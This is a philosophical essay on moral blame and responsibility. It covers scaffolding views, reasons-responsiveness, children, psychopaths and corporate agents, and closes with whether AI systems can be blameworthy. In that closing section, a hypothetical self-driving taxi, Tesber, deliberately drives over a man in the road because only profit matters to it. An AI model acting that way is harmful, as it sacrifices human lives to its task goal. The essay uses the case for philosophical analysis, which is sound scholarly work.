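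Philosophers call blame proleptic when the target's ability to respond to it may depend on the blame itself. De Mesel (2020), in *Addressed Blame and Hostility*, discusses an example of this that Benjamin Bagley takes from E. M. Forster's *Howards End*. Henry Wilcox once had a mistress, and his wife Margaret forgave him, but he refuses to let her sister stay in the house because the sister has a lover. Margaret furiously demands that he see the connection between the two affairs. Bagley thinks that Henry's values aren't yet settled, and that Margaret's blame gives him an opportunity to settle them.

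De Mesel objects that this doesn't explain why Margaret should be hostile. You may be ready to oppose someone if he hurts your daughter, but the mere possibility doesn't justify hostility now. According to De Mesel, Margaret is accusing Henry of having bad values, while leaving him room to show that she is wrong. Similarly, the hope that the nine-year-old will learn is a good reason to talk to her, but her father's anger would have to be justified by what she has already done. If she could not have known, what he says is false, however much she learns from it. McGeer's comparison with skills suggests a reply, because a beginner can have enough skill for criticism to be accurate and still need that criticism to improve.

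*A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility (2023)* quotes McGeer's test for a responsible agent, which requires only a "susceptibility to the scaffolding power of the reactive attitudes", provided the agent experiences them as a form of moral address. This proviso seems to exclude a dog that learns from scolding, because the dog learns what displeases its owner, whereas the girl takes her father to be telling her what she owed the boy. The test is easier to pass than Wallace's if it includes agents who are still acquiring the ability to respond to moral reasons. But someone susceptible to blame can also learn the wrong lesson from it, as the daughter might in Fricker's example of the father who opposes schooling for girls.

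### The wrong kind of reason

A standard objection to all these theories is that blame's usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for blaming anyone. Strawson wrote that "to speak in terms of social utility alone is to leave out something vital". Hieronymi, whom Wang discusses, uses pride as an example. She can't take pride in her children's accomplishments in order to build up their self-esteem, even if pride has that effect. Similarly, the fact that resenting a colleague would improve your reputation doesn't show that he has done anything to resent.

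The objection also has a moral side. If useful effects were enough to justify blame, a hospital could justifiably reprimand an innocent pharmacist for a colleague's mistake, because this would make staff more careful and signal the hospital's commitment to safety. Protest theories are less vulnerable, because a protest against something the pharmacist never did is mistaken, however much good it does. But defenders of these theories who justify blame by the benefits of protesting, such as greater solidarity among victims, face the same objection.

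Wang replies that the objection applies most clearly to attitudes, which people can't adopt at will. People can decide whether to voice their blame, and they may voice it partly to protest or to start a conversation. Wang adds that a function of blame gives someone a reason to blame only if she adopts it as her own aim and it contributes to a morally good system. If blame also served to keep outsiders down, that would be a reason against blaming.

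This reply doesn't explain why we may blame only wrongdoers. Piovarchy answers that question with a two-level justification, which he traces to John Rawls and finds most fully developed in Vargas. The benefits of blame justify having the practice, and the rules of the practice determine whom people may blame, based on what the person has done. Basketball, for example, has rules against fouls partly to stop players from gaining unfair advantages and to keep the game enjoyable. But a referee who sees a foul penalizes it without considering whether this player gained anything or whether the crowd would enjoy the penalty.

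On this view, the pharmacist's innocence is enough to rule out blame. A practice that allowed people to blame the innocent would be a poor way to encourage cooperation, because people who expect blame whatever they do have less reason to behave well. The two-level view also explains why it makes sense to blame someone who will never offend again. If people punished only when punishment would prevent further wrongs, anyone planning a single offence could expect to go unpunished. Piovarchy concludes that a practice may deter people more effectively if its participants do not aim at deterrence.

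The view also allows people to blame for the right kind of reason. A patient can resent a careless pharmacist because he didn't care enough about her safety, without thinking about what resentment does for society. The view has more trouble with rare cases in which breaking the rules would do more good and nobody would find out. If the hospital's managers could frame the innocent pharmacist in complete secrecy, it is unclear why they should follow a rule justified only by its good effects. Piovarchy suggests that defenders can require any acceptable practice to treat scapegoating as wrong. This gives the right answer, but the wrongness of scapegoating then no longer depends on the effects of the practice.

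The two-level view also does not establish basic desert. It explains why people should blame only those who have culpably done wrong, but not why wrongdoers should suffer even if no good comes of it. McGeer thinks that an adequate theory must show that responsible agents genuinely deserve praise and blame, and she regards doing so as the main advantage of her view.

On the two-level view, a stubborn adult can remain a fit target even if blame never improves him, because the rules apply to kinds of agents and blame helps most adults behave well. If a kind of agent never learned from blame, moral training would be no reason to include it in the practice of blame, though protest and signalling still might be. Altehenger and Menges use blame's functions to argue that it can make sense to blame AI systems, but they treat whether those systems can be blameworthy as a separate question.

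## The capacities a target needs, tested on children, psychopaths and companies

Theories of blame disagree about what a fit target needs, but many require some ability to recognise reasons and act on them, which philosophers call reasons-responsiveness. Children, psychopaths and companies each seem to have only part of this ability, so they help show which parts matter.

### Recognising reasons and acting on them

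Philosophers traditionally hold that someone is blameworthy for an act only if she had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this knowledge condition from the basic capacity that makes someone a responsible agent. A nurse who gives a patient penicillin because the hospital's records omit his allergy doesn't meet the knowledge condition. She has an excuse for this act but remains a fit target of blame in general, unlike a toddler who feeds the same pills to his brother, because the toddler lacks the basic capacity.

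In the best-known account of control, *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (2012) say that, as a first approximation, an agent has the relevant control over an action if the action comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. They use "mechanism" to mean the process that actually produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation.

They ask about this process rather than whether the agent could have done something else because of cases that Harry Frankfurt made famous in 1969. Suppose a man finds a wallet and decides to keep it. Unknown to him, a neuroscientist was ready to make him keep it if he wavered, but never had to intervene. The man could not have returned the wallet, yet he seems as blameworthy as any other thief. Without interference, his own deliberation would have led him to return it if he had seen the owner coming back with a policeman.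 If the neuroscientist had stepped in, a different process would have produced the action, and the man would have had a good excuse.

Fischer and Ravizza divide responsiveness into receptivity, which is recognising reasons, and reactivity, which is acting on them. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains why they settled on a moderate standard. If responsibility required agents to respond to every sufficient reason, everyone who acts against their better judgement would have an excuse, including a man who eats a colleague's lunch knowing he shouldn't. But requiring only that some reason would have stopped the agent is too lenient. A shoplifter who is unmoved by the law, the owner's livelihood or his own children's shame would pass that test if he would stop when the shop played a certain song, though he hardly seems in control.

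Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns. They respond by requiring an understandable pattern of receptivity, which must include some moral reasons, but only weak reactivity. Reactivity is weak if there is at least one possible situation in which the same process would lead the agent to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. They think this is enough because a process that can react to one such reason can react to any.

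Alfred Mele's example of a man with agoraphobia casts doubt on this. The man would leave his house if it caught fire, but he can't bring himself to leave it for his daughter's wedding. It seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding just because he would have left in a fire. A similar problem arises for receptivity. An employer might recognise most moral reasons but, because of how she grew up, be unable to see that a servant's exhaustion matters. She meets the general standard, yet she could not have recognised this reason. Both cases suggest asking whether the agent can respond to the particular kind of reason at stake, and how different the circumstances would have to be before the agent acted on it. The answers will often be a matter of degree.

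### If he could have, why didn't he?

A man promises to collect his neighbour's ten-year-old son from the station, but stays at home to watch the end of a football match. He knows the boy is waiting, and he is normally able to keep promises. In *The Hard Problem of Responsibility* (2015), McGeer and Philip Pettit ask why having this ability should make him blameworthy if it simply failed to operate. This is the puzzle behind McGeer's Scaffolding View.

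Hieronymi (2007), in *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame*, takes up an older form of the problem from Gary Watson. A woman has a drink she ought not to have. If she is reckless, she thinks the drink is worth the consequences. If she is weak-willed, she judges that she should stop but drinks anyway. If she is compulsive, she makes the same judgement but can't resist. The weak-willed and compulsive drinkers make the same judgement and both drink, so the difference must be that the weak-willed drinker could have resisted.

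Michael Smith explains this difference by comparing what each drinker would have done in similar situations. The weak drinker would have put the glass down if she had been a little less tired, or if a friend had caught her eye, whereas the compulsive drinker would have drunk in nearly all such situations. This gives "could have" a clear meaning and explains how self-control comes in degrees. But what the weak drinker would have done in slightly different situations doesn't explain why she should answer for what she did in this one.

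McGeer and Pettit answer that "you could have done it" is both a report about a capacity and a kind of exhortation, as when a coach tells a disappointed runner that she has a faster race in her. As on the Scaffolding View, such encouragement helps sustain the ability it presumes. A reproach could therefore make the man more reliable, but this does less to explain why he should answer for the boy he has already left at the station.

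Another answer is that he is blameworthy because he gave a football match more weight than a child waiting alone, not because he had the capacity. His capacity matters because it allows his conduct to show this, whereas sleeping through the afternoon under heavy medication would not. On this view, the failure isn't a breakdown that happened to him. This seems the better answer, and it fits Strawson's emphasis on quality of will.

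However, it only works where a failure shows something about what the agent cares about. Ayars describes capacitarianism, the view that someone can be culpable for a wrong she was unaware of because she had the capacity to notice it but didn't. A review on the legal website Jotwell gives the example of a driver who fails to see a pedestrian because he is looking at his own reflection. His vanity at least connects the accident with his concerns. Another driver might watch the road, care a great deal about pedestrians and still miss one. He had the capacity to see her, but his failure to use it reveals no disregard. The hard problem remains in his case, and it is reasonable to be more hesitant about blaming him.

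### Children

Very young children recognise some moral reasons. In a standard experiment, researchers describe kinds of misbehaviour and ask whether each would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Neil Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, reports that children as young as three accept talking in class if the teacher permits it, but say that hitting and pulling hair would still be wrong. Psychologists call the rule against talking conventional and the rules against hitting and pulling hair moral. A three-year-old who pulls her brother's hair may therefore know something about why she shouldn't, but she is much less able to stop herself or to foresee how he will feel about it tomorrow.

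These abilities also develop at different rates for different kinds of conduct. An eight-year-old may understand almost as well as an adult that she should share a cake she promised to share, but have little idea of what it would mean for a classmate if she posted his secret online, where strangers could read it for years. She would then be close to a fit target for breaking the promise but far from one for posting the secret, so there is no good answer to whether she is a fit target in general.

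English courts used to ask a question like this about each offence. Until 1998 they presumed that a child aged 10 to 13 could not be guilty unless the prosecution showed that he knew his act was seriously wrong and not merely naughty. Parliament then abolished the presumption, so a ten-year-old can now be guilty without such evidence. A fixed age is easier to apply and treats children of the same age alike. But it ignores differences in what children understand, such as those between a child who understands violence at eight and one who still doesn't understand fraud at twelve.

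Most people think that a child with half-developed abilities deserves milder blame than an adult. One possible reason, suggested by R. Jay Wallace's theory, is that doing the right thing is harder for her, so it would be unfair to expect as much. Another is that she only partly understood what she was doing, so her act shows less ill will. These reasons usually go together, but one can apply without the other. Suppose a twelve-year-old knows exactly how humiliating his joke will be for a classmate, but can hardly resist performing for an audience. The first reason for milder blame applies to him, but the second doesn't, because he understood what he was doing and the joke was no less unkind.

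Parents often reproach children before blame is fitting. Strawson described bringing up a child as a shifting compromise between the objective and participant attitudes, in which "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". A father who gravely tells his two-year-old that biting hurts is rehearsing. Doing so may teach her something, but if he also resents her, he is mistaken about her. If at six she bites a boy to get his toy, then goes back to comfort him when he cries, she evidently understands what she did to him. Some real indignation is then fitting, though less than an adult would deserve.

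The reproach may be useful at both ages, so the father can't judge from its usefulness when real blame has become fitting. He needs evidence of what the child understands. If she had only looked round to check that nobody was watching, he could conclude that she expected a punishment, but not that she knew what was wrong with biting.

### Do psychopaths understand morality?

Many philosophers think that adult psychopaths are permanently in the position of the child who only looks round. Psychopathy is a clinical category whose features include superficial charm, habitual lying, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy and guilt. Researchers usually measure it with Robert Hare's checklist, on which the normal threshold is 30 out of 40. On the usual description, psychopaths can reason well enough about money or travel but lack moral competence. Watson, Levy and David Shoemaker conclude that psychopaths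 are at most slightly accountable. T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert think that they can still be blameworthy.

The usual description draws heavily on an experiment by the psychologist R. J. R. Blair (1995), which tested whether men in secure psychiatric treatment distinguished moral rules from conventional ones. David Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, explains that the sample included only ten psychopaths, all white men, and that six of them failed to draw the distinction in the normal way. They said that breaking even a conventional rule would be wrong regardless of what the authorities said. Blair had expected them to treat moral rules like conventional ones instead, as though hitting someone would be fine if the authorities allowed it.

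Blair suggested that the men were trying to look reformed because they wanted to be released. That is plausible, but it makes the result hard to use, because if they were exaggerating their respect for rules, their answers don't show what they believed. If they were sincere, it is at least as natural to conclude that they regarded every rule as moral.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the test to remove this incentive. They gave it to 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy and to a comparison group outside prison. They asked participants to sort the acts into two categories and told them that half of the acts would be wrong even if there were no rule against them, so nobody could look good by condemning everything. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts,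 although some components of the score did, as did IQ. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

Levy objects that the later study tested something different. Blair asked the men what they themselves thought, whereas the later study in effect asked them to predict what most people think, which an anthropologist could do for a community whose morality she rejects. Telling participants how many acts belonged in each category also made the task easier. Levy adds that offenders who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist did somewhat worse, as expected if lack of empathy causes the difficulty.

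Other attempts to repeat Blair's result have had mixed success. On Levy's account, a study of adolescent offenders by Dolan and Fullam (2010) partly supports Blair, so Sackris goes too far in writing that every attempt has failed. In that study, the more psychopathic adolescents could tell which acts people call moral wrongs, but were unreliable at saying which would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed them.

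Studies using tests other than the one on moral and conventional rules have found only small differences. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 such studies, with 4,376 participants in total. Some asked people to resolve dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a train that would otherwise kill five others. Others asked which considerations matter most in deciding a moral question. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to the dilemmas and 0.10 with less developed reasoning, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

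Even on the larger figure, psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers. That figure is also weak evidence of moral incapacity, because the researchers counted willingness to kill one person to save five as the unusual answer, and many moral philosophers think it is the right one. The results fit a suggestion by Maaike Cima and colleagues, whom Marshall and colleagues discuss, that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

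Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the 2012 study, now defends the stronger claim that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, he distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from appreciating its wrongness, as many insanity laws do. He draws on an experiment in which he and his collaborators tested how words such as "murder" affected a judgement prisoners made less than a second later. Among prisoners low in psychopathy, the words automatically prompted negative responses. Among those high in psychopathy, the effect was much weaker or absent, although unpleasant words with no moral meaning affected them normally.

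This doesn't contradict the earlier study, since someone might sort acts correctly without having the usual reactions to them. Responses this quick are also harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire. But a homicide detective who has heard the word "murder" every day for thirty years may no longer react to it, and may still appreciate better than most people what is wrong with killing. The finding is therefore more direct evidence of a lack of ordinary moral feeling than of a lack of understanding. The post also gives no sample sizes.

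Some writers doubt that anyone fits the usual description of a psychopath. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* argues that anyone able to govern himself rationally can also understand moral considerations. If psychopaths can't understand them, they should also have wider problems with reasoning, and the article finds evidence that they do. Sackris argues from neuroscience that the brain has no separate system for moral judgement, so an injury or disorder could not disable moral judgement and leave other kinds of judgement intact.

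The second argument doesn't establish its conclusion. Reading is a recent invention that relies on parts of the brain with other functions, yet some people who reason and speak normally have great difficulty reading. A person's moral judgement might likewise be worse than the rest of his thinking even if no part of the brain were devoted to it. Still, the evidence doesn't justify treating a diagnosis of psychopathy as proof of moral incapacity. Philosophers' arguments about psychopaths are best understood as arguments about people who lack moral competence, whether or not most psychopaths lack it.

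### Is contempt enough?

Suppose a man who lacks moral competence beats a stranger for his wallet. Levy argues that we should largely excuse him, because his act doesn't have the same content as a normal robber's. Levy imagines a psychopath who doesn't bother to help hunt down escaped slaves, in a community that expects everyone to do so. He has broken what his neighbours regard as a moral rule, but he shows no ill will. Levy says that breaking a genuine moral rule looks the same to him, since in both cases he is ignoring something that only other people care about. If he isn't blameworthy for failing to help with the hunt, he should be largely excused for breaking the genuine rule.

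This comparison leaves out the victim. The man can hear the stranger screaming as he beats him, but he disregards nobody's suffering by staying at home during the hunt. Levy accepts that the man may know he is causing distress and deliberately ignore it, but denies that he ignores it as a distinctively moral reason.

In *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (2021), a reply to Dana Nelkin, Talbert thinks ignoring the distress is enough for blame. The robber can't judge that the stranger's moral standing is no reason to hold back, because he lacks the concept. But he understands other kinds of reasons, and can see wanting a beer as a reason to rob a shop. He can therefore judge that the stranger's pain is no reason to stop, and that judgement conveys contempt. Scanlon and Smith similarly think that blame responds to how someone weighs reasons, which requires general rational ability but not moral competence.

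Nelkin doubts that someone without moral competence can be cruel in the sense that would make him blameworthy. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley's comparison of psychopathy to colour-blindness suggests an argument for this doubt. A driver who can't see red misses the red light, rather than judging that it is no reason to stop. Perhaps the robber is likewise blind to the importance of the stranger's pain, rather than judging it unimportant.

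The strength of the comparison depends on what the robber lacks. If he understands that the stranger is in pain, and what pain is like, but feels nothing about it, he isn't like the colour-blind driver, because he has the relevant fact and acts on the same sort of fact whenever he avoids pain himself. In that case Talbert's argument is convincing. But if he can't understand what the stranger is going through, he may lack the fact itself. Levy quotes a rapist who said that he didn't really understand his victims' fear, because "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant". A man who doesn't find fear unpleasant may know that his victim is afraid without knowing what is bad about it.

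Another of Levy's arguments concerns the ability to imagine oneself in the past and future. He thinks killing or injuring a person is especially serious because it disrupts the plans by which she shapes her life. Some psychopaths seem to have no such plans. One prisoner said he intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he was qualified for none of these jobs. Levy suggests that if he can't see himself as someone with a future to work towards, he can't fully grasp what he takes from a victim. At most, he can understand the harm as the kind done to an animal that is not a person.

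Levy acknowledges that this applies less to psychopaths who pursue careers successfully. Where it does apply, it supports only reduced blame. People blame a man who kicks a dog for fun, though less than if he kicked a child. If the robber's act is like kicking the dog, he too deserves some blame, and exempting him altogether would require a further argument.

The two sides are closer than they appear. According to Jotwell, Watson thinks we can blame the psychopath for his cruelty without holding him morally accountable, and Talbert can accept that it is futile to ask the robber for remorse. But they disagree about whether it is a mistake to resent him. If resentment is a demand on the robber, as Watson thinks, the robber has to be able to understand it. If it is instead the stranger's refusal to accept that his own pain doesn't matter, the robber's contempt is enough to warrant it.

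Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that because psychopaths are not accountable, courts should find them not guilty by reason of insanity or under a similar rule, and then confine them in secure institutions for management and treatment. Confinement would be a precaution and not a sanction for what they did. But the measured differences in moral judgement are small, so courts would need evidence about what each defendant could understand. A checklist score is not enough, particularly since the checklist counts a lack of remorse towards the diagnosis that would excuse the defendant.

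### Group agents

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry blamed several individuals, but also found that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. A prosecution of the company for manslaughter failed, because the law at the time required that someone senior enough to represent the company be personally guilty of the crime. Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss the disaster in *Group Agency* (2011) and argue that a company can be blameworthy in its own right.

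List and Pettit first have to show that there is an agent to blame. A crowd running for shelter is just many people who happen to be doing the same thing. A company can hold views and pursue aims over time, and List and Pettit argue that its views need not be those of its members. Suppose a three-person safety committee at a ferry company has to decide whether a ship with a damaged door may sail. The rules allow it to sail if, and only if, the weather is safe, a temporary repair is sound and the crew has the right training.

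| | Is the weather safe? | Is the repair sound? | Is the crew trained? | Should the ship sail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bilal | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Clara | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member thinks the ship should stay in port, but on each condition the committee votes two to one for "yes". If the committee adopted the majority view on every question, it would contradict its own rules. The company has to explain its decisions to inspectors and insurers, so it can't hold both that all the conditions are met and that the ship may not sail. One solution is to vote only on the conditions and let the decision follow from them. The ship then sails, and the company holds a view that no member of the committee holds.

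Other groups can face the same problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on connected questions like these if it accepts whatever consistent views each member holds, gives all members equal weight and treats every question in the same way. To be consistent, a group must sometimes reject the majority view on a question.

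If the repair fails and passengers drown, Anna, Bilal and Clara can't escape blame by saying that they each thought the ship should stay in port. They could see what decision their votes would produce, and any of them could have refused to sign it or asked for another vote. The example shows that the company's judgement can differ from that of everyone in it, but not that the company is to blame instead of them.

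List and Pettit set three conditions for a group agent to be responsible. It must face a choice that matters morally, as a ferry company does when it decides whether to sail. It must be able to judge what is good or bad, right or wrong about its options, and have access to the evidence it needs to do so. And it must have the control needed to choose between them.

A company can meet the condition about judgement if its procedures allow members to raise moral questions and let the answers guide what it does. A company whose procedures admitted only questions about profit could not form moral judgements, so its indifference would seem to excuse it from blame. The people who designed it that way could still be blameworthy. Pettit also thinks there can be good reason to hold such a company responsible before it fully qualifies, to make it develop the ability, much as parents do with children.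 This shows that treating the company as responsible would be useful but, as with children, it doesn't show that blaming it is already fitting.

Control is more contentious, since a company acts only through people. If an officer decides to leave port, nothing seems left for the company to control. List and Pettit reply with a comparison. When water boils in a sealed flask, the flask breaks because the water is boiling, even though one molecule makes the crack. If that molecule hadn't done it, another would have. Similarly, a company can organise its timetables, checks and promotions so that someone will take the ship out without inspecting the doors. The company then controls whether its officers tend to do this, even though the officer on duty controls whether he does it today. The comparison fits the ferry disaster as the inquiry described it, but it fits less well when an officer breaks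 rules that the company has tried hard to enforce.

### Can a company feel guilty?

Amy Sepinwall objects that these conditions leave out emotion. In *Blame, Emotion, and the Corporation* (2017), she argues that a fit target of blame must be able to feel guilt, and that a company can't feel anything. Its directors and employees may feel dreadful about the passengers who drowned, but those feelings aren't the company's. If blame is meant to make its target feel the wrong it did, blaming the company can't achieve that.

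Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that a company can have the functional equivalent of guilt, a state that does what guilt does in a person. A guilty person accepts that she did wrong, keeps thinking about it even when she would rather not, wants to make amends and becomes less likely to do it again. Björnsson and Hess argue that a company can have commitments and dispositions that play the same role, and that the feeling of guilt isn't needed for blame to be appropriate.

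Suppose that after a sinking the ferry company admits its fault before investigators have established it, and offers families more than a court would award. It lets its safety officers cancel sailings, and still does so ten years later, when a rival with a faster timetable is taking its customers. Its managers raise the sinking whenever someone proposes a short cut, and new managers do the same because the company trains people to do so and promotes those who do. Unlike a press release expressing deep regret, this is a change in how much weight the company gives to passengers' lives that lasts even when it is expensive.

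The company may still lack something important, depending on what blame is. On Douglas Portmore's view, to blame someone is to represent them as deserving to feel bad, so a company that can't feel bad can't be a fit target. Fining the company doesn't solve this, because the people who suffer are its shareholders and employees. The argument from communication also requires guilt, but its reason is that guilt shows the wrongdoer has acknowledged the wrong. A man whose medication dulls his feelings can acknowledge that he broke a promise and put it right. If that is enough in his case, Sepinwall needs another reason to require that a company be able to feel.

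She could say that the man understands what he did because he has had feelings in the past, whereas a company never has. The ferry company knows why drowning matters only because its staff know what it is to be afraid and to lose someone. It could replace them all with people who feel nothing for the passengers but carry out the same procedures perfectly for their bonuses. If functional guilt is enough, the company would be as fit a target as before. Many people would hesitate to say so, perhaps because nobody involved would still see the drownings as a reason for the rules. Björnsson and Hess could answer that such a company would soon go wrong in situations its procedures didn't cover. That is probably true, but it makes the company's claim to moral competence depend on its staff's understanding.

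## Whether an artificial agent can be blameworthy

A company can draw on its staff's understanding of what it is to be afraid or to lose someone. An artificial agent has no staff, so it can be blameworthy only because of its own goals, judgements or feelings. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that goals are enough. They think some present and near-future AI systems can show a lack of good will even if those systems feel nothing and couldn't understand a reproach.

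### Travis and Tesber

Travis drives a taxi and cares only about profit. He has learned that driving fast earns him more, and that traffic rules are worth following except when nobody is watching. One night he finds a man lying in a lane too narrow to drive around him. Stopping or turning back would take time, his passengers are deep in conversation, and nobody else is around, so he drives over the man. Tesber is a self-driving taxi that has the same goal and has learned the same things about speed and rules. It detects a man in the lane, registers that nobody is watching, infers that driving over him is the most efficient option, and does so.

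Travis is ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues think the same is true of Tesber. They rely on a theory from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014), on which to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, meaning for its own sake. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is blameworthy for its conduct if the explanation is that it intrinsically desires something bad, or that it lacks an intrinsic desire for something good.
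2. AI systems such as Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
3. On the road, Tesber intrinsically desires only profit, so it has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
4. The lack of this desire explains why Tesber drove over the man.
5. Tesber is therefore blameworthy for driving over him.

The first step doesn't require an agent to know the correct moral theory, because wanting to relieve suffering or tell the truth counts as wanting part of what is good. A healthcare robot that acted from an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering would show good will, while a combat drone whose only desire was to kill people would show ill will.

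The conclusion concerns attributability alone. It means that we can fittingly judge Tesber ruthless and disapprove of what it did, not that Tesber deserves punishment or owes anyone a justification. Altehenger and colleagues use this limit to answer people who find the conclusion too strange to believe.

This limit makes the conclusion easier to accept but also brings it close to what Smart called dispraise. A safety inspector could call Tesber dangerous just as a shopper grades an apple low. Altehenger and colleagues reply that ruthlessness, unlike a bruise on an apple, is the kind of trait that makes disapproval fitting. They are right about ruthlessness, so their argument depends on whether Tesber is literally ruthless or only behaves as a ruthless driver would.

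### What a machine could want

To defend the second step, Altehenger and colleagues go through the four main theories of desire.

| Theory | What a desire is | What follows for Tesber |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | A disposition to do whatever one believes will bring something about | It desires profit, because it does whatever it represents as profitable |
| Teleofunctionalist | A state whose function is to cause such actions | It desires profit if design or learning gave one of its states this function |
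| Reward | A state of a learning system that treats something as a reward | It desires profit if representing a profit strengthens the processes that led to it |
| Phenomenological | A disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure | Nobody knows, because it is unsettled which physical systems can feel |

A functionalist might object that Tesber has no beliefs, because real beliefs help to produce speech. But by that standard, infants, most animals and people with severe aphasia would also have no beliefs, and therefore no desires. A teleofunctionalist might object that functions come from evolution. In that case, even a robot that processed information exactly as people do would have no desires, which is hard to believe.

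Arpaly and Schroeder hold the reward theory. Suppose Louis is learning to dance with Ella. She steps forward, he steps back, and she smiles. Her smile sets off a learning signal in his brain that makes him more likely to step back next time. On the reward theory, Louis's wanting people to smile at him consists in his being set up to learn from smiles in this way. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, works similarly. A program tries something, and positive feedback strengthens whatever led to the attempt.

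The reward theory fits Tesber better than it fits language models if Tesber keeps learning as it drives. Developers typically train a language model with rewards and then fix its internal settings before release, so it no longer learns from its conversations with users. On a strict reading of the theory, the model had desires during training and lost them on release, although it behaves exactly as it did at the end of training. A functionalist would say it still has them. The case for desires in a released language model therefore depends mostly on the first two theories.

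### How simple could the machine be?

The fourth step is that a missing desire explains what Tesber did. Not every absence explains something. We can say that crops failed because the rains didn't come, but not because aliens didn't give every creature on Earth eternal life, even though either event would have saved them. Arpaly and Schroeder answer that the rains could easily have come. Similarly, a programmer could easily have given Tesber a desire to avoid killing people, or Tesber could have learned one. With that desire, it would have stopped.

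Altehenger and colleagues use this condition to answer the objection that their theory makes toddlers and rattlesnakes blameworthy. Biology prevents a toddler or a dog from acquiring such a sophisticated desire, so its absence doesn't explain what they do. They add that it wouldn't be a serious problem if the theory did include them, since only attributability is at stake.

The condition makes blameworthiness depend on how easily someone else could have changed the agent, which seems wrong. Suppose vets develop a cheap injection that gives dogs a lasting desire not to hurt people. If an owner doesn't bother with it and her dog bites a child, the dog lacks a desire that it could easily have had. The owner is at fault, but the dog is no more ruthless than dogs are today.

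The argument also seems to apply to very simple machines. Suppose a robotic lawnmower learns which routes cut the most grass on one charge, and it runs over a hedgehog. On a simple functionalist view, the mower wants only to cut grass. The manufacturer could easily have fitted a sensor to make it stop for animals. Yet hardly anyone would disapprove of the mower rather than the manufacturer.

Defenders can reply that stopping at warm obstacles is not the same as wanting to spare animals. Arpaly and Schroeder require a desire for the good to involve the right concepts, and the mower has no concept of harm. But Tesber must then meet the same standard. The story says that Tesber detects a man and calculates what it would lose by avoiding him. If "man" is just a label for one kind of obstacle, Tesber fails the standard for the same reason the mower does. If Tesber represents him as someone who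 will die, and gives that no weight, the comparison with Travis is much stronger, because we naturally assume that Travis has that knowledge too. A language model may be a better candidate than Tesber, since it can at least describe in detail what the man's death would mean for him and his family.

### From companies to machines

Other philosophers, including Scanlon, Smith and Talbert, think quality of will lies in an agent's judgements about reasons. Altehenger and colleagues set such theories aside because they don't want to assume that machines can judge what is right. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that nothing in principle prevents machines from doing so. He treats a company as a kind of AI system that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics. If a company can be a fit target of blame, so can an electronic system that meets the conditions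 he and Pettit set for companies. The first condition is that it can judge its options right or wrong and respond to those judgements.

List doesn't think we can call a machine responsible just because it would be convenient. Doing so might close a responsibility gap, in which an AI system does harm and no person seems properly responsible. But a hurricane can also do great damage for which nobody is responsible, and that doesn't make the hurricane responsible.

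List acknowledges a weak point in the comparison between AI systems and companies. A company can discuss whether it acted wrongly because its managers can, whereas an AI system has no members to give it this ability. He replies that different mechanisms might produce the same ability. That may be so, but the example of companies doesn't show that electronics can produce this ability without people, so we need separate evidence about machines.

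In 2021 List described two ways to build a system that might meet his conditions, though he did not claim that any existing system did. Engineers could write moral rules into it, which would make it easier to check in advance, but nobody knows how to state all the rules. Or they could train it on examples, which might capture more of morality but would be harder to verify. Developers of current language models rely heavily on training, and their models can assess moral cases that nobody prepared them for and refuse requests on moral grounds. Researchers can therefore now test existing systems against List's first condition. Because trained systems are hard to verify, it remains uncertain how far a model's stated judgements control what it does.

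### Borrowed meaning

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models cannot be morally responsible, however well they discuss ethics. In his view, responsibility requires the ability to make commitments, and an agent can make commitments only if its thoughts mean something to it. When a woman sees a dog in a yard and thinks "there is a dog", her thought is about the dog whether or not anyone interprets it. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Philosophers call the kind of meaning the woman's thought has intrinsic intentionality, and the kind the thermometer's reading has derived intentionality.

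Keshet thinks language models have only the derived kind. They learn statistical patterns in text, calculate the probability of each possible next word, and pick one partly at random. This random picking is the "sampling" in his title, and he is right that it isn't choosing. But the case for agency doesn't depend on the randomness. Developers can turn it off, and a model that always picks the most probable word raises the same questions. Calling a model a word predictor also leaves out how it arrives at its predictions, much as describing a speech as a series of tongue movements leaves out why the speaker gave it.

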